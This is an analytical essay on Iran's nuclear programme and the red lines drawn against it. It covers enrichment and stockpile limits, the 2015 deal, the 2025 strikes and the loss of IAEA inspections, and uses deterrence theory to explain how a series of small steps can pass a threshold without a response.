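Whether Iran crossed Netanyahu's line depends on whether one counts its total output or only its stock of gas. Total output passed 240 kg in the winter after the speech, which JCFA described as well above the line, but the stock of gas never reached it. The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn't Crossed Israel's Nuclear Red Line* recounts that in April 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former chief of Israeli military intelligence, declared that "the Iranians have crossed the red line". Netanyahu replied within days that they had not, evidently because he was counting only the gas that Iran could feed straight into centrifuges.

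That count assumes that Iran could not readily turn the oxide back into gas. Olli Heinonen, the IAEA's former chief inspector, argued that Iran had found a way around the line. The Washington Institute quotes him as saying that Iran could convert the oxide back "within a week". The Arms Control Association thought that recovering uranium already in fuel plates would take several months.

By the IAEA's figures for November 2013, the gas contained about 132 kg of uranium, and Iran had made oxide containing another 88 kg. Only about 29 kg of that uranium was in finished fuel assemblies. The other 59 kg and the gas together held 191 kg of uranium, compared with about 162 kg in a 240 kg stock of gas. If Iran could recover most of the uranium in the oxide outside the assemblies, it had enough for a bomb while staying under the line as Netanyahu counted it.

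Whether the line restrained Iran at all is harder to establish. The gas stock grew by about 15 kg a month in autumn 2012 but by only 3 or 4 kg a month in 2013, as the total neared 200 kg. One would expect this if Iran were managing the stock to avoid an attack. But Iran had set aside 96 kg for conversion before Netanyahu spoke, and it had a reactor to fuel. His threat did not slow enrichment, and at most it influenced the form in which Iran kept its uranium.

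### Two deals

In November 2013 Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) reached an interim deal, which took effect in January 2014. Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent and, within six months, to dilute its near-20 percent gas or convert it to oxide. In return it got limited sanctions relief. Inspectors later confirmed that Iran had done both, according to Iran Watch's summary of their findings. Netanyahu called the deal a "historic mistake". By his own measure he should have welcomed it, according to the Belfer Center's essay, because it would remove nearly 200 kg of the gas that had worried him.

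The full agreement followed in July 2015. It barred Iran for fifteen years from enriching uranium above 3.67 percent, keeping more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, or doing any enrichment at Fordow. The negotiators chose these limits and the cap on centrifuges to secure the one-year breakout time. Iran sent most of its low-enriched stock to Russia, and sanctions relief began in January 2016.

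After Iran had defied the limit of zero enrichment for nine years, the six powers replaced it with a looser limit of 3.67 percent, which worked for a time. The Security Council replaced its old demand with the terms of the deal, but kept a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the earlier resolutions.

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Iran was within the enrichment limits at the time and stayed within them for about another fourteen months. It then openly abandoned them, after the other side had stopped providing what it had promised in return. The years from 2014 to 2019 therefore do not support the salami argument, because Iran did not exceed the limits gradually in small steps.

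### Back up to 60 percent

Iran abandoned the limits gradually. In July 2019 it let its stock exceed 300 kg, and a week later it raised its enrichment to 4.5 percent. It announced each move in advance and said it would reverse them if it got the sanctions relief promised in the agreement. By November 2020 Iran had 2,442.9 kg of enriched uranium, twelve times the limit, but was still enriching to only 4.5 percent, according to Iran Watch (2020). Someone tracking only the enrichment level would have seen little change over those sixteen months.

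Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021, under a law that its parliament had passed after the killing of a leading nuclear scientist. In April it began enriching to 60 percent, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. The move to 60 percent alarmed outsiders more, but the move to 20 percent covered more than twice as much of the work needed to reach 90 percent. Neither move led to an open attack. Talks on reviving the 2015 agreement began that April and eventually failed.

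In January 2023 Iran produced very small amounts of uranium enriched to about 84 percent. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* attributes this partly to the way Iran had connected its advanced centrifuges, which could more easily produce weapons-grade material. Iran told inspectors that the level had fluctuated unintentionally. This was possible, since brief overshoots do happen when a cascade starts up. In 2012 inspectors had found particles above 20 percent at Fordow, and the IAEA judged Iran's account of them "not inconsistent" with its own assessment. If a red line were set at the highest level ever detected, a state could cross it by accident, or cross it deliberately and claim it was an accident.

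The last limit before the strikes was an informal, unwritten understanding that Washington and Tehran reached in mid-2023. Iran slowed its accumulation of 60 percent uranium and curbed attacks by allied militias on American forces, while the United States eased its enforcement of sanctions on Iranian oil. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* recounts that Iran returned to the faster rate in November, immediately after an IAEA Board meeting ended without a formal censure. American officials held off from censure again in March 2024, partly because they feared Iran would expand its programme in response. Early that year Iran reduced its 60 percent stock for the first time by diluting a little of it, but not enough to change its breakout time. The Board censured Iran in mid-2024, for the first time since November 2022.

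By then Iran had also passed the point that Netanyahu described in 2012, when it would have enough medium-enriched uranium to make a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material within months or weeks. Iran came within that range in 2022 by accumulating a bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a higher level than he had described. Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants for more than two years after that, and by June 2025 the stock was over ten times as large.

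### The strikes and the loss of inspection

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty that governs inspections. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites, according to a later IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026). It did not concern enrichment to 60 percent, which such an agreement allows if the state declares the work. On the same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day.

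The Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. Together the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent for four years and had not recently passed a new enrichment limit. Israel and the United States struck when they did partly because Iran's defences had been weakened and because of what they believed it might do next.

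The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began. By this time the agency was measuring the mass of the uranium alone, not of the gas. The stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this does not mean Iran has one.

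On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September, and inspectors returned to several undamaged facilities, including the Tehran reactor. Later that month Britain, France and Germany used snapback to restore the UN sanctions, and Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement, as Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported. Snapback also revived the Security Council's original demand that Iran suspend all enrichment, but Iran rejects the demand. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking Iran to account for its stockpile, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

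The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the fighting damaged more nuclear facilities. By June there was a ceasefire, but the two sides were still exchanging attacks and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. That month the IAEA told its members that it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium and could not say whether Iran was still enriching. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026), the only facility inspectors had visited since February was the Bushehr power station, whose reactor was running on Russian fuel. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on material as highly enriched as Iran's.

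On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time since 2006. The reason, according to Murphy (2026) in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, was Iran's breach of its non-proliferation obligations. The 2006 referral had led to the Council's demand for zero enrichment. By the 2026 referral, the United States, a permanent member of the Council, had bombed Iran, and nobody outside the country could count its uranium.

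Grossi's next report, dated 13 November, said his agency could not verify the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent or locate 8,599.6 kg of low-enriched uranium, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Concerned About an Enrichment Facility of Unknown Location in Isfahan* (2026), an Arabic newspaper article. Seventeen months after Iran declared the Isfahan plant, inspectors had still not seen it or its design plans. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA report also says the agency knows neither the plant's exact location nor whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant lies in a network of tunnels at Isfahan. Grossi had said in March that he thought a significant part of the 60 percent stock was there.

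None of this shows that Iran has moved the material towards a weapon. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) quotes the IAEA as saying that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". In June Grossi had described a "widespread impression" that the stock was still where it had been before the first strikes. That is much weaker evidence than the agency had from its near-daily inspections in Iran before June 2025.

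Iran and its critics disagree about who is to blame for the loss of knowledge. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, told the Board in November that it "has a cause", namely the bombing of facilities under inspection, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. Iranian officials also fear that inspectors' findings could help the United States and Israel choose new targets. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning, according to ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* (2026), an Iranian account hostile to them. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's nuclear programme, said that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes. In early December neither side showed any sign of giving way.

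The strikes destroyed or disabled most of Iran's known enrichment capacity, which two decades of sanctions had not done. But they also ended the inspections that any limit on enrichment depends on.

### Which limits held

Iran passed the Security Council's demand for zero enrichment without suffering an open attack, and it did the same with each ceiling in the 2015 agreement once it decided to stop observing them. Whether it crossed Netanyahu's 2012 red line depends on what the line meant. If the line applied only to gas enriched to near 20 percent, Iran respected it until the interim deal made it irrelevant. If it meant being a few weeks from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, Iran crossed it by 2022 and Israel attacked in 2025. On that reading, the threat did not deter Iran from expanding its stock tenfold before the attack, which came more than two years after the crossing,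 though the strikes could still be called late enforcement.

The limits Iran observed longest came with sanctions relief. It kept to the interim deal for two years and the 2015 agreement for about three and a half, while the 2023 understanding lasted only months. All three depended on that relief as well as on fear of the consequences, so they are weak evidence that a threat alone can hold a state at a chosen point on a scale. Iran's restraint over its gas stock in 2013 is the best evidence that a threat alone can do this, though the reactor's need for fuel may partly explain it.

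Iran has never openly enriched uranium to the 90 percent limit. Up to June 2025, inspectors had found only traces near 84 percent. Iran may have stopped at 60 percent because it feared an attack, because 60 percent already gave it most of what it wanted, or because its leaders had not decided to build a bomb. Outside observers can't tell which from its restraint alone. Since the strikes, inspectors have been unable to confirm that the restraint continues.

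## Where could a line short of the bomb be drawn?

In September 2012 Barack Obama and Benjamin Netanyahu both promised to stop an Iranian bomb, but put their red lines in different places. Obama told a reporter that "we're not going to accept Iran having a nuclear weapon". Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran earlier, before it had the capability to build one. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) works out what each leader had to assume about bomb-making for his line to make sense.

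### A weapon or the capability to build one

Many American politicians sided with Netanyahu. Mitt Romney, that year's Republican presidential candidate, drew his line at a "nuclear weapons capability", and 74 senators took a similar position in a letter to Obama that December. Commentators understood the phrase to mean one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, even without evidence that Iran intended to make a weapon or could do so quickly. Israel's line of 240 kg of near-20 percent uranium was stricter still, because Iran would have needed another month or two to enrich that stockpile into one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

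Hymans and Gratias find that, under the capability line, a significant quantity is in effect a bomb, on the grounds that a state could turn the material into a working weapon without testing it. Obama's line rests on the assumption that Iran would test a device before building an arsenal, and that other countries would detect the test. Supporters of the earlier line worried about verification. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, said that if Iran went to the threshold without assembling a weapon, he did not know how anyone would verify that it had stopped there.

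Hymans and Gratias side with Obama, mainly because of what other countries have done. Of the ten states generally thought to have built nuclear weapons, they believe that only Israel almost certainly deployed them without a test. Other scholars add South Africa and Pakistan, but Hymans and Gratias think South Africa tested secretly in 1979, and they cite a former Pakistani president who said his country had no operational weapons until about a year after its 1998 tests. Fissile material was also a poor guide to whether North Korea had a working weapon. American officials credited it with one or two weapons in the early 1990s because of its estimated plutonium stock, yet its first test, in 2006, largely failed.

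Hymans and Gratias disagree with the many analysts who expected Iran to copy Israel in keeping a bomb unacknowledged. They argue that Israel's secrecy depended on unusual conditions. Israel's institutions could keep the programme out of politics, and the United States agreed in 1969 to tolerate the bomb if Israel did not acknowledge it. Israel had no nuclear-armed rival in the region, and its scientists reportedly had data from French tests. Iran had feuding factions, nuclear-armed adversaries and a poor engineering record, and the United States was hostile to it.

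Hymans and Gratias also compiled a list of 35 Iranian flight tests of medium-range missiles and space rockets between 1998 and 2012. Four of the first seven failed, but Iran kept testing, with 11 tests up to 2004 and 24 from 2006 onwards. Israel apparently did not flight-test a ballistic missile from its own territory until 1987, nearly twenty years after it first deployed them. Hymans and Gratias infer that Iran's leaders would not trust an untested bomb.

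Iran's missile tests are weaker evidence than the history of other nuclear programmes. Iran kept testing missiles after the Security Council banned the tests in 2010, which shows that it would risk sanctions. But no government had said it would go to war over a missile test, whereas a nuclear test would have crossed Obama's line, so a leader could reasonably test missiles often and never test a bomb.

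Hymans and Gratias ask when outsiders should begin to treat Iran as a nuclear-armed state. A nuclear test may be the best answer, but it could still be a bad moment to attack. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, describes how Iran could exploit a line at testing. It could enrich a large stock of uranium, hide and disperse it, build several crude devices and then test one. An attacker would then have more targets to hit and could not be sure of destroying every bomb.

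Later events support part of each side's case. By June 2025 Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for about ten bombs, and there was no public evidence that it had built one, so having a significant quantity was not the same as having a weapon. But Hymans and Gratias had accepted that a secret, untested arsenal would become more plausible if Iran expelled inspectors. The IAEA withdrew its last inspectors soon after the June 2025 fighting ended, and although some later returned to undamaged sites, the agency can no longer account for the uranium.

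### Four weaknesses of a red line

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, treats a crisis as a contest over faits accomplis, meaning gains that a state simply takes, leaving its adversary to accept or try to reverse them. Red lines are one way the adversary tries to prevent such gains. Altman and Nicholas Miller later applied this approach to nuclear proliferation and identified four weaknesses that a proliferating state can exploit: a red line may be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

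Crossing an arbitrary line by a small amount changes little, so it hardly seems worth punishing. The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use and which can help a state make plutonium, at 130 tonnes. Iran exceeded the cap twice in 2016, each time by less than a tonne, and nobody reimposed sanctions. Altman and Miller draw here on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that rivals settle more easily on limits that stand out from the alternatives, such as a river or a complete ban.

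If a line is imprecise, the two sides can disagree about which acts cross it. Israel pledged in the 1960s not to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East, but did not accept that an untested and unannounced bomb would count as introducing them. American warnings to Iran have also been vague. Brewer and Miller, in *A Redline for Iran?*, quote Robert Malley, President Biden's envoy for Iran, who said the United States would not "sit idly by" if the programme got "too close for comfort". Iran could not tell from this how much enrichment the United States would tolerate.

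A government may have reasons to keep a red line vague. Lebovic points out that if the line is explicit, the other state knows how far it can safely go, and the government that drew it may have to act just to protect its credibility. But a vague line can also put credibility at risk. In August 2012 Obama warned Syria not to use chemical weapons, without specifying how much use would trigger a response or what the response would be. When he later conceded that Syria might have used them and did not respond forcefully, critics said he had damaged American credibility.

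An incomplete line leaves open another way to the same goal. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and both pressed it to stop. The pressure stopped the test, but South Africa went on to build a handful of weapons in secret, as Levite and Dalton recount.

A state can cross an unverifiable line without giving outsiders clear proof. Iran acknowledged its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow only after other governments had learned of them. Intelligence agencies have also reported nuclear work that was not happening, most notably in 2002, when American agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

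These weaknesses vary in degree, and a line may also fail for unrelated reasons. In 1984 the Reagan administration asked Pakistan not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. Pakistan exceeded that level and kept receiving American aid for several years. The limit was arbitrary and hard to verify, but Washington also wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan and might have overlooked breaches of a better limit too.

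### Six candidate lines

The table applies the four criteria to six possible lines for a country in Iran's position. The ratings are rough judgements and do not come from Altman and Miller.

| Line | Is it a natural stopping point? | Is it precise? | Can outsiders verify it? | What could the state still do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No, except at zero | Yes, apart from brief overshoots | Yes, at inspected plants | Add centrifuges and enlarge its stock below the limit |
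| Stockpile | Only roughly, at one bomb's worth | Yes, if it specifies the enrichment level and chemical form | Yes, at inspected plants | Add centrifuges or convert uranium to a form that does not count |
| Breakout time | No | No, because estimates depend on assumptions | In part, through the stocks and centrifuges inspectors can count | Design a weapon or enrich at a secret plant |
| Weaponisation work | Partly, since some experiments have few civilian uses | No, because much of the research has other uses | Rarely | Accumulate fissile material |
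| Assembled weapon | Yes | Mostly | Very rarely | Make all the parts and keep them separate |
| Nuclear test | Yes | Mostly, though a state may call a test peaceful | Yes | Build an untested arsenal |

Limits on enrichment levels and stockpiles are the easiest lines to check while there is time to act. But 21 percent enrichment is little different from 20 percent, and a country with a large plant can prepare for a bomb at either level. These limits also leave room for dispute over what to count, as Netanyahu's red line did when Iran turned part of its uranium gas enriched to nearly 20 percent into oxide.

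An assembled weapon is a much more natural place to draw the line, but outsiders are unlikely to see one. Pakistan reportedly began making nuclear weapons in the early 1990s and kept the cores, warheads and delivery vehicles apart. Levite and Dalton describe states at this stage as hours or days from a usable bomb. A rule against assembly would have allowed Pakistan to get that close.

A nuclear test is hard to hide. The organisation preparing to enforce a global test ban has built a network of sensors that, Hymans and Gratias argue, makes a secret test practically impossible. But a test is a late signal, because the state must already have built at least one device. The purpose of a test can also be disputed. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, and Lebovic notes that the international reaction was mild compared with the response to its military tests in 1998.

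Weaponisation work lies between these stages. Banning it would target the bomb more directly than limiting reactor fuel would. Levite and Dalton suggest that experiments on the implosion of heavy metals are one possible sign that a state has reached the threshold. But much of the work can be done on computers and in small workshops, so it is far harder for inspectors to detect than uranium is to measure.

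The 2015 agreement dealt with these trade-offs by setting several limits at once, each clear enough for Iran to know whether it was complying. Lebovic adds that restrictions can reinforce one another, because a hidden programme may have to draw workers or material from one that inspectors watch. Using several numerical limits makes the line more complete but no less arbitrary, and it gives a state more opportunities for small breaches.

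### What breakout time leaves out

Breakout time covers only the production of enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Levite and Dalton set out five areas in which a state has to make progress to reach the threshold:

- **Fissile material:** highly enriched uranium or plutonium for the core.
- **Weaponisation and system integration:** the people, knowledge and facilities to build a working warhead around the core.
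- **Delivery vehicles:** a means of carrying the warhead to its target and setting it off there.
- **Militarisation:** the command arrangements, training and security that armed forces need to handle nuclear weapons.
- **Policy and strategy:** a plan for keeping the option open, using it politically and moving quickly to production.

A state does not have to develop its fissile material, warhead and missile at the same pace. One state may have a large stock of near-weapons-grade uranium but no warhead small enough for a missile, while another has a tested missile and a good warhead design but little uranium. Analysts concentrate on the uranium because it is a bottleneck they can observe and count. The IAEA's mandate likewise covers fissile material and related activities, and no international body has a formal mandate to check the other parts of a weapons programme.

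Breakout time doesn't count the work of preparing a device, so how far it falls short of the time to a bomb depends on when a state does that work. Suppose Iran needed two weeks to enrich the uranium and six months to prepare a device. Its breakout time would be two weeks regardless of when it prepared the device. If it started both tasks together, it would have a bomb after about six months. If it had already finished everything except the core, it would need only a little more than two weeks.

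This mattered in July 2024, when the US director of national intelligence reported a change in Iran's activities. *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024) quotes the report as saying the activities "better position" Iran to produce a nuclear device if it chose to. If those activities included design work, they would have brought Iran closer to a bomb without changing its breakout time. Noronha, who wrote for an American group that favours a hard line on Iran, wanted policymakers to declare a red line and prepare to enforce it.

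Breakout estimates also assume that a state uses plants and material that outsiders know about, but it might instead "sneak out" by enriching uranium secretly. Levite and Dalton expect this to take longer than an open rush, but they think it would be extremely difficult to estimate rigorously how much longer. Calculating breakout time requires knowing the stockpile and the number and type of centrifuges, which a state sneaking out would conceal. Inspectors have been unable to supply either of these for Iran since June 2025, so any current breakout estimate rests largely on guesses.

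Because of these omissions, a breakout time can make a country seem closer to a usable nuclear weapon than it is, or further away. A country with a breakout time of two weeks may still have to build a warhead and a way to deliver it, while one with a breakout time of a year may have a plant that nobody has found.

Even well-informed experts who use all five measures may disagree about how close a state is to a bomb. Levite and Dalton explain that a programme's own scientists know what they have done but may not foresee the remaining problems, because they may never have built a weapon. They also have reasons to please their superiors. Iraqi scientists seem to have promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically possible.

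Foreign experts tend to estimate a state's progress towards a bomb from their own countries' programmes, which may be decades old and have put more weight on safety or reliability than a new nuclear state would. They may also know about sabotage and overestimate the delay it has caused. Political leaders then use the estimates for their own ends, some to raise alarm and others to calm it. These problems strengthen Brewer and Nephew's objection to the one-year red line of 2019, which was that Washington and Tehran would probably disagree about where it was.

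### Measurements and intent

Lebovic's more basic objection to these lines is that governments debate uranium stocks and centrifuges because they can count them, when the real disagreement is over what Iran wants. Technical evidence does not settle that disagreement. People who think a bomb would do little for Iran prefer a distant or vague line, while those who expect Iran to use a bomb, or to threaten its neighbours with one, want a much earlier line.

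Lebovic draws a comparison with the Cold War. American hawks and doves spent years arguing over missile numbers and loopholes in arms treaties, but their real disagreement was about Soviet aims. It faded after the Soviet Union accepted inspections under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and agreed in 1991 to cut its long-range forces. By then the American view of Soviet intentions had changed, though Lebovic observes that the structure of the Soviet nuclear force had not changed significantly.

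Governments also treat similar capabilities differently. Japan and South Korea have more developed nuclear industries than Iran, and Lebovic writes that by some measures they are the greater proliferation threat. Neither country faces threats of attack over its nuclear capabilities. The United States signed a civil nuclear agreement with India even after India had tested nuclear weapons.

Where a country draws a line can also depend on its military strength. Israel was less able than the United States to destroy deeply buried plants, so it had reason to act before Iran moved more of its work underground. Its line therefore depended partly on how long it thought its own bombers would be effective. Lebovic sees this difference between the two countries as one source of the dispute between their governments.

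Some hawks have proposed drawing the line at conduct that reveals bad intentions, such as North Korea's withdrawal from its treaty obligations in 2003 or Iran's decision in 2006 to stop observing stricter inspection rules. Lebovic finds this risky too, because a state may refuse to cooperate for several reasons, and lack of access can lead outsiders to exaggerate a threat, as it did with Iraq.

His argument is more useful for explaining why people disagree about lines than for drawing one. Intentions can change without any visible sign, and a threat can deter only if the other side knows what would trigger it. A limit on uranium at least gives both governments something to check. Measurements can also be evidence of intent. Levite and Dalton point out that Iran had no plausible civilian use for several bombs' worth of near-weapons-grade uranium. But the stock's size and enrichment level could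 not show whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon or only wanted the ability to build one.

### The treaty's undefined boundary

International law sets no clear line either. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but the treaty does not define where manufacture begins. Levite and Dalton conclude that a state can reach the threshold while complying with both the treaty and its inspection agreement, and that the negotiators knew this.

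The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no limit on enrichment, which made it easier to accept. Many governments would renounce nuclear weapons only if they could keep the option of building them in an emergency, and the treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if its supreme interests are at risk. Governments also accepted inspections because they understood that they could still produce and stockpile fissile material. The treaty relied instead on an expectation that this material would be difficult to make and hide, and that most states without nuclear weapons would not accumulate much of it. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent went against that expectation.

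The treaty defines recognised nuclear powers more exactly, as states that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Hymans and Gratias cite this reliance on explosions to support drawing the line at testing. But the treaty bans other states from manufacturing a device, whether or not they explode it, so a country could break the treaty long before it tested anything.

Levite and Dalton think a state has presumably gone too far if it could assemble a weapon within hours or days, and has arguably passed the threshold once it has made the core and other components. These tests don't cover a wide range of earlier work, including most of what Iran is publicly known to have done at its enrichment plants. To forbid that work, other governments need a separate agreement, such as the 2015 deal, or a binding Security Council resolution. Without either, a government that threatens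 to attack over a particular enrichment level is threatening force over something the treaty itself does not prohibit.

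## Why can a series of small steps pass a threshold without a response?

Some of the limits Iran exceeded, including the ceilings in the 2015 agreement, were clear and easy for inspectors to check. So flaws in the lines, such as vagueness or arbitrariness, explain only part of what happened. The rest depends on how the government that drew the line weighs a small step now against a response with serious drawbacks.

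Thomas Schelling explained salami tactics in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with the example of a child whose parent has told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in the water, which hardly counts as going in. When the parent lets this pass, the child stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He wades about at the same depth, then goes slightly deeper, arguing that the depth averages out. Before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

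The child gets his way partly because "in the water" has no exact boundary and partly because no single move is worth a quarrel. A Cold War example depends more on the vague boundary. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, describes a scenario in which the Soviet Union takes West Berlin without ever appearing to invade. After some border clashes, it sends in a division to keep order. It then closes the road to the city, claiming a sovereign right to do so. When the city runs short of supplies, East Germany offers to provide them. At each step, the Western powers could tell themselves that this was not an invasion. The notes conclude that the American threat had to deter salami tactics as well as an open invasion, and that Americans had to want to carry it out when the time came.

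That second requirement is hard to meet even for a government that isn't bluffing. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the same book, Schelling observes that governments have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when they had to act.

### Ten steps and one strike

A government may let a series of small steps pass if it weighs each one alone. Suppose a rival takes ten steps towards a goal, and each does the government 3 units of irreversible harm. A strike would do the government 10 units of harm and prevent all the remaining steps. If the government compares the strike only with the next step, it weighs 10 against 3 each time, doesn't strike, and suffers 30 units of harm in total. If it expects all ten steps from the start, it compares 30 with 10 and strikes before the first.

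A defender who thinks ahead will therefore not let a rival pass the threshold just because the steps are small. The defender needs another reason to wait, and the table shows three possible reasons by changing one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost of waiting | Cost of striking now | What the defender does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | Strikes before the first step |
| Doubt: the chance of each further step is 75%, not 100% | about 8.5 on average | 10 | Waits |
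| Hope: a strike will cost 4 after the next step, not 10 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10 | Waits for one step |
| No way to commit: a strike costs 35, not 10 | 30 | 35 | Never strikes |

In the case of doubt, the rival may stop for good at any point. The first step has a 75 percent chance of happening, the first two have a 56 percent chance, and so on. Each step does 3 units of harm, so the expected harm from all ten is about 8.5 units, which is less than the defender would lose by striking. The expected harm from the remaining steps falls as fewer are left, so the defender keeps waiting. Waiting usually turns out well, because the rival takes all ten steps only about one time in eighteen. When it does, the defender loses 30 units, even though waiting was the better choice at every stage.

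A sensible defender would become more pessimistic with each step, but it might do so too late. If it put the chance of each further step at 80 percent from the start, it would expect 10.7 units of harm and strike. If it reached that estimate only after two steps, it would expect just under 10 units of harm from the other eight and still hold back. Each step gives the defender better evidence that the rival is persistent, but leaves less harm for a strike to prevent.

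A defender can justify delaying once in the hope that a strike will become easier, if it then does become easier. If it doesn't, and the defender renews that hope after every step, all ten steps will pass without a response. Waiting can also make a strike harder, as Israel feared when Iran began moving enrichment underground.

When a strike would mean a loss of 35 for the defender, it would rather accept all ten steps than carry out its threat. It would still benefit from being able to commit to striking, because a rival who believed the threat would not take the first step, and the defender would lose nothing. Without a way to commit, the defender cannot make the rival believe the threat.

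Declaring a red line in public is one way to create such a bond. INSS (2022), an Israeli security think tank, describes a declared line as a limit that a government deliberately places on its own freedom to act. In the example, suppose the defender would lose another 10 units, in reputation, by backing down after a public threat. It would then lose 40 by accepting all ten steps and 35 by striking, so striking would be the better choice.

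The example spreads the harm evenly over the ten steps, which does not fit a bomb programme well. If the first nine steps did no harm and the tenth did 30, the defender could safely wait through all nine, provided it could see the tenth coming and still stop it.

### Bargaining over future power

Gradual concession can also happen when both sides are far-sighted and well informed, as the political scientist James Fearon showed with a model in 1996. In the model, two states repeatedly divide territory or other resources. The resources are valuable in themselves and also improve their owner's chances in a war, so a state that gives some up will be in a weaker position the next time they bargain. Either state can fight instead of agreeing, but both would suffer losses in a war.

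If the states can transfer resources in small amounts, the result is what Fearon calls gradual appeasement, or salami tactics. The stronger state demands an amount that the weaker one would rather give up than fight over. The transfer makes the stronger state stronger still, and it demands more. If small transfers greatly change the odds in a war, the weaker state eventually loses all or nearly all it has. If they change the odds less, the concessions lead to a stable division. These results hold under a wide range of bargaining procedures.

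War becomes more likely when power would shift in one large jump. Suppose the defender values fighting now at 45 units, after allowing for the risk of defeat and the cost of war. If a small concession would reduce the value of fighting next year to 43, the defender will keep the peace as long as peace brings it at least 2 units in the meantime. If one large concession would reduce that value to 5, it needs 40. Leaving aside the fact that states value future gains less than present ones, the defender fights when:

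W₁ − W₂ > B

W₁ is the value of fighting now, W₂ is the value of fighting after the shift, and B is the most the defender can gain from peace in between. The rival could promise to make up the difference later, but once it was stronger it would have little reason to keep that promise. Powell (2006) found the same basic problem behind preventive wars, behind attacks meant to gain the advantage of striking first, and behind disputes over assets that affect future power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938.

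A rival should therefore take small steps, and a defender is most likely to fight just before a step that would abruptly shift the balance of power. Iran's history roughly fits this pattern. Moving from 5 to 20 to 60 percent enrichment did little to change who would win a war, but a usable bomb could have changed a great deal. According to Levite and Dalton, Israel attacked in 2025 after apparently concluding that Iran was moving beyond the threshold towards a weapon.

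Fearon's model fits Iran imperfectly, because in the model the defender hands over what the rival gains, while Iran produced its own uranium. States can also negotiate over the shift in power itself, as they did in the 2015 deal. Iran sent most of its low-enriched uranium to Russia, which lengthened the time it would need to make bomb material, so other governments did not have to rely entirely on its promises.

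### Why governments wait

Levite and Dalton find that governments tend to procrastinate when a state approaches the nuclear threshold. Officials hope that more information will settle their doubts, or they want to avoid a failure while they are in office. In the 1950s and 1960s, American officials discussed preventing China from acquiring nuclear weapons but reached no conclusion, and from the late 1980s they did much the same over North Korea. Israeli leaders arguably procrastinated too, before bombing nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

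Levite and Dalton consider Israel's delay over Iran the most telling of these cases. Israeli officials debated an attack for years but did not launch one until June 2025, more than four years after Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent.

Levite and Dalton also expect governments to reject using force to keep a state from reaching the threshold, even if they might use force to stop the state from going further. Leaders worry about escalation and the size of the military commitment needed to succeed. Above all, they worry that even a successful strike would only delay the programme and might make the other state more determined to build a bomb.

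Some of these concerns change the calculation in the ten-step example. A leader who expects to leave office after three more steps weighs only 9 units of harm from those steps against the 10 from a strike. A strike that stopped only the next three steps would also prevent just 9. In either case the leader waits, even if certain that the rival will take all ten steps.

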